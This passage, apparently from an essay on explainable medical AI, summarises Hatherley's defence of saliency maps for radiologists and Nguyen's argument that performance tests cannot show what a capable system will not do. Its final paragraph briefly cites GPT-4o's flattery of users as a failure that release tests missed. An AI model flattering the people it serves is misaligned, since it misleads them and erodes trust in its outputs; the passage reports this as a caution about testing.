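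Hatherley and colleagues defend a middle position, that explanations can be useful even if they do not reproduce a network's reasoning. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung problems when they also saw saliency maps. The maps made the radiologists more likely to follow correct outputs and to overrule wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues also cite experiments that found the opposite, including one in which people did worse with explanations than without.

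They also accept that such explanations cannot reliably reveal when a network depends on a shortcut, as the tests with planted bugs found. Their defence therefore applies much more to a doctor deciding whether to accept one output than to an engineer trying to find out why a network keeps making the same mistake. They reject the idea that the black-box problem has a single solution. An earlier thesis, *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023), concludes that improving accuracy will not be enough to make medical AI safe, and that its effects on the doctor-patient relationship also need attention.

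Nguyen thinks the case for relying on performance weakens as systems become more capable. Tests work well for measuring what a system can do. To prevent serious harm, developers also need to know what it will not do, including in situations that differ from its training, and no set of tests can cover all of those. A hospital can check a pneumonia network on its own patients before using it. OpenAI could have caught GPT-4o's flattery with a suitable test, but the tests that decided the release did not include one, and the next failure may be of a kind nobody has measured.
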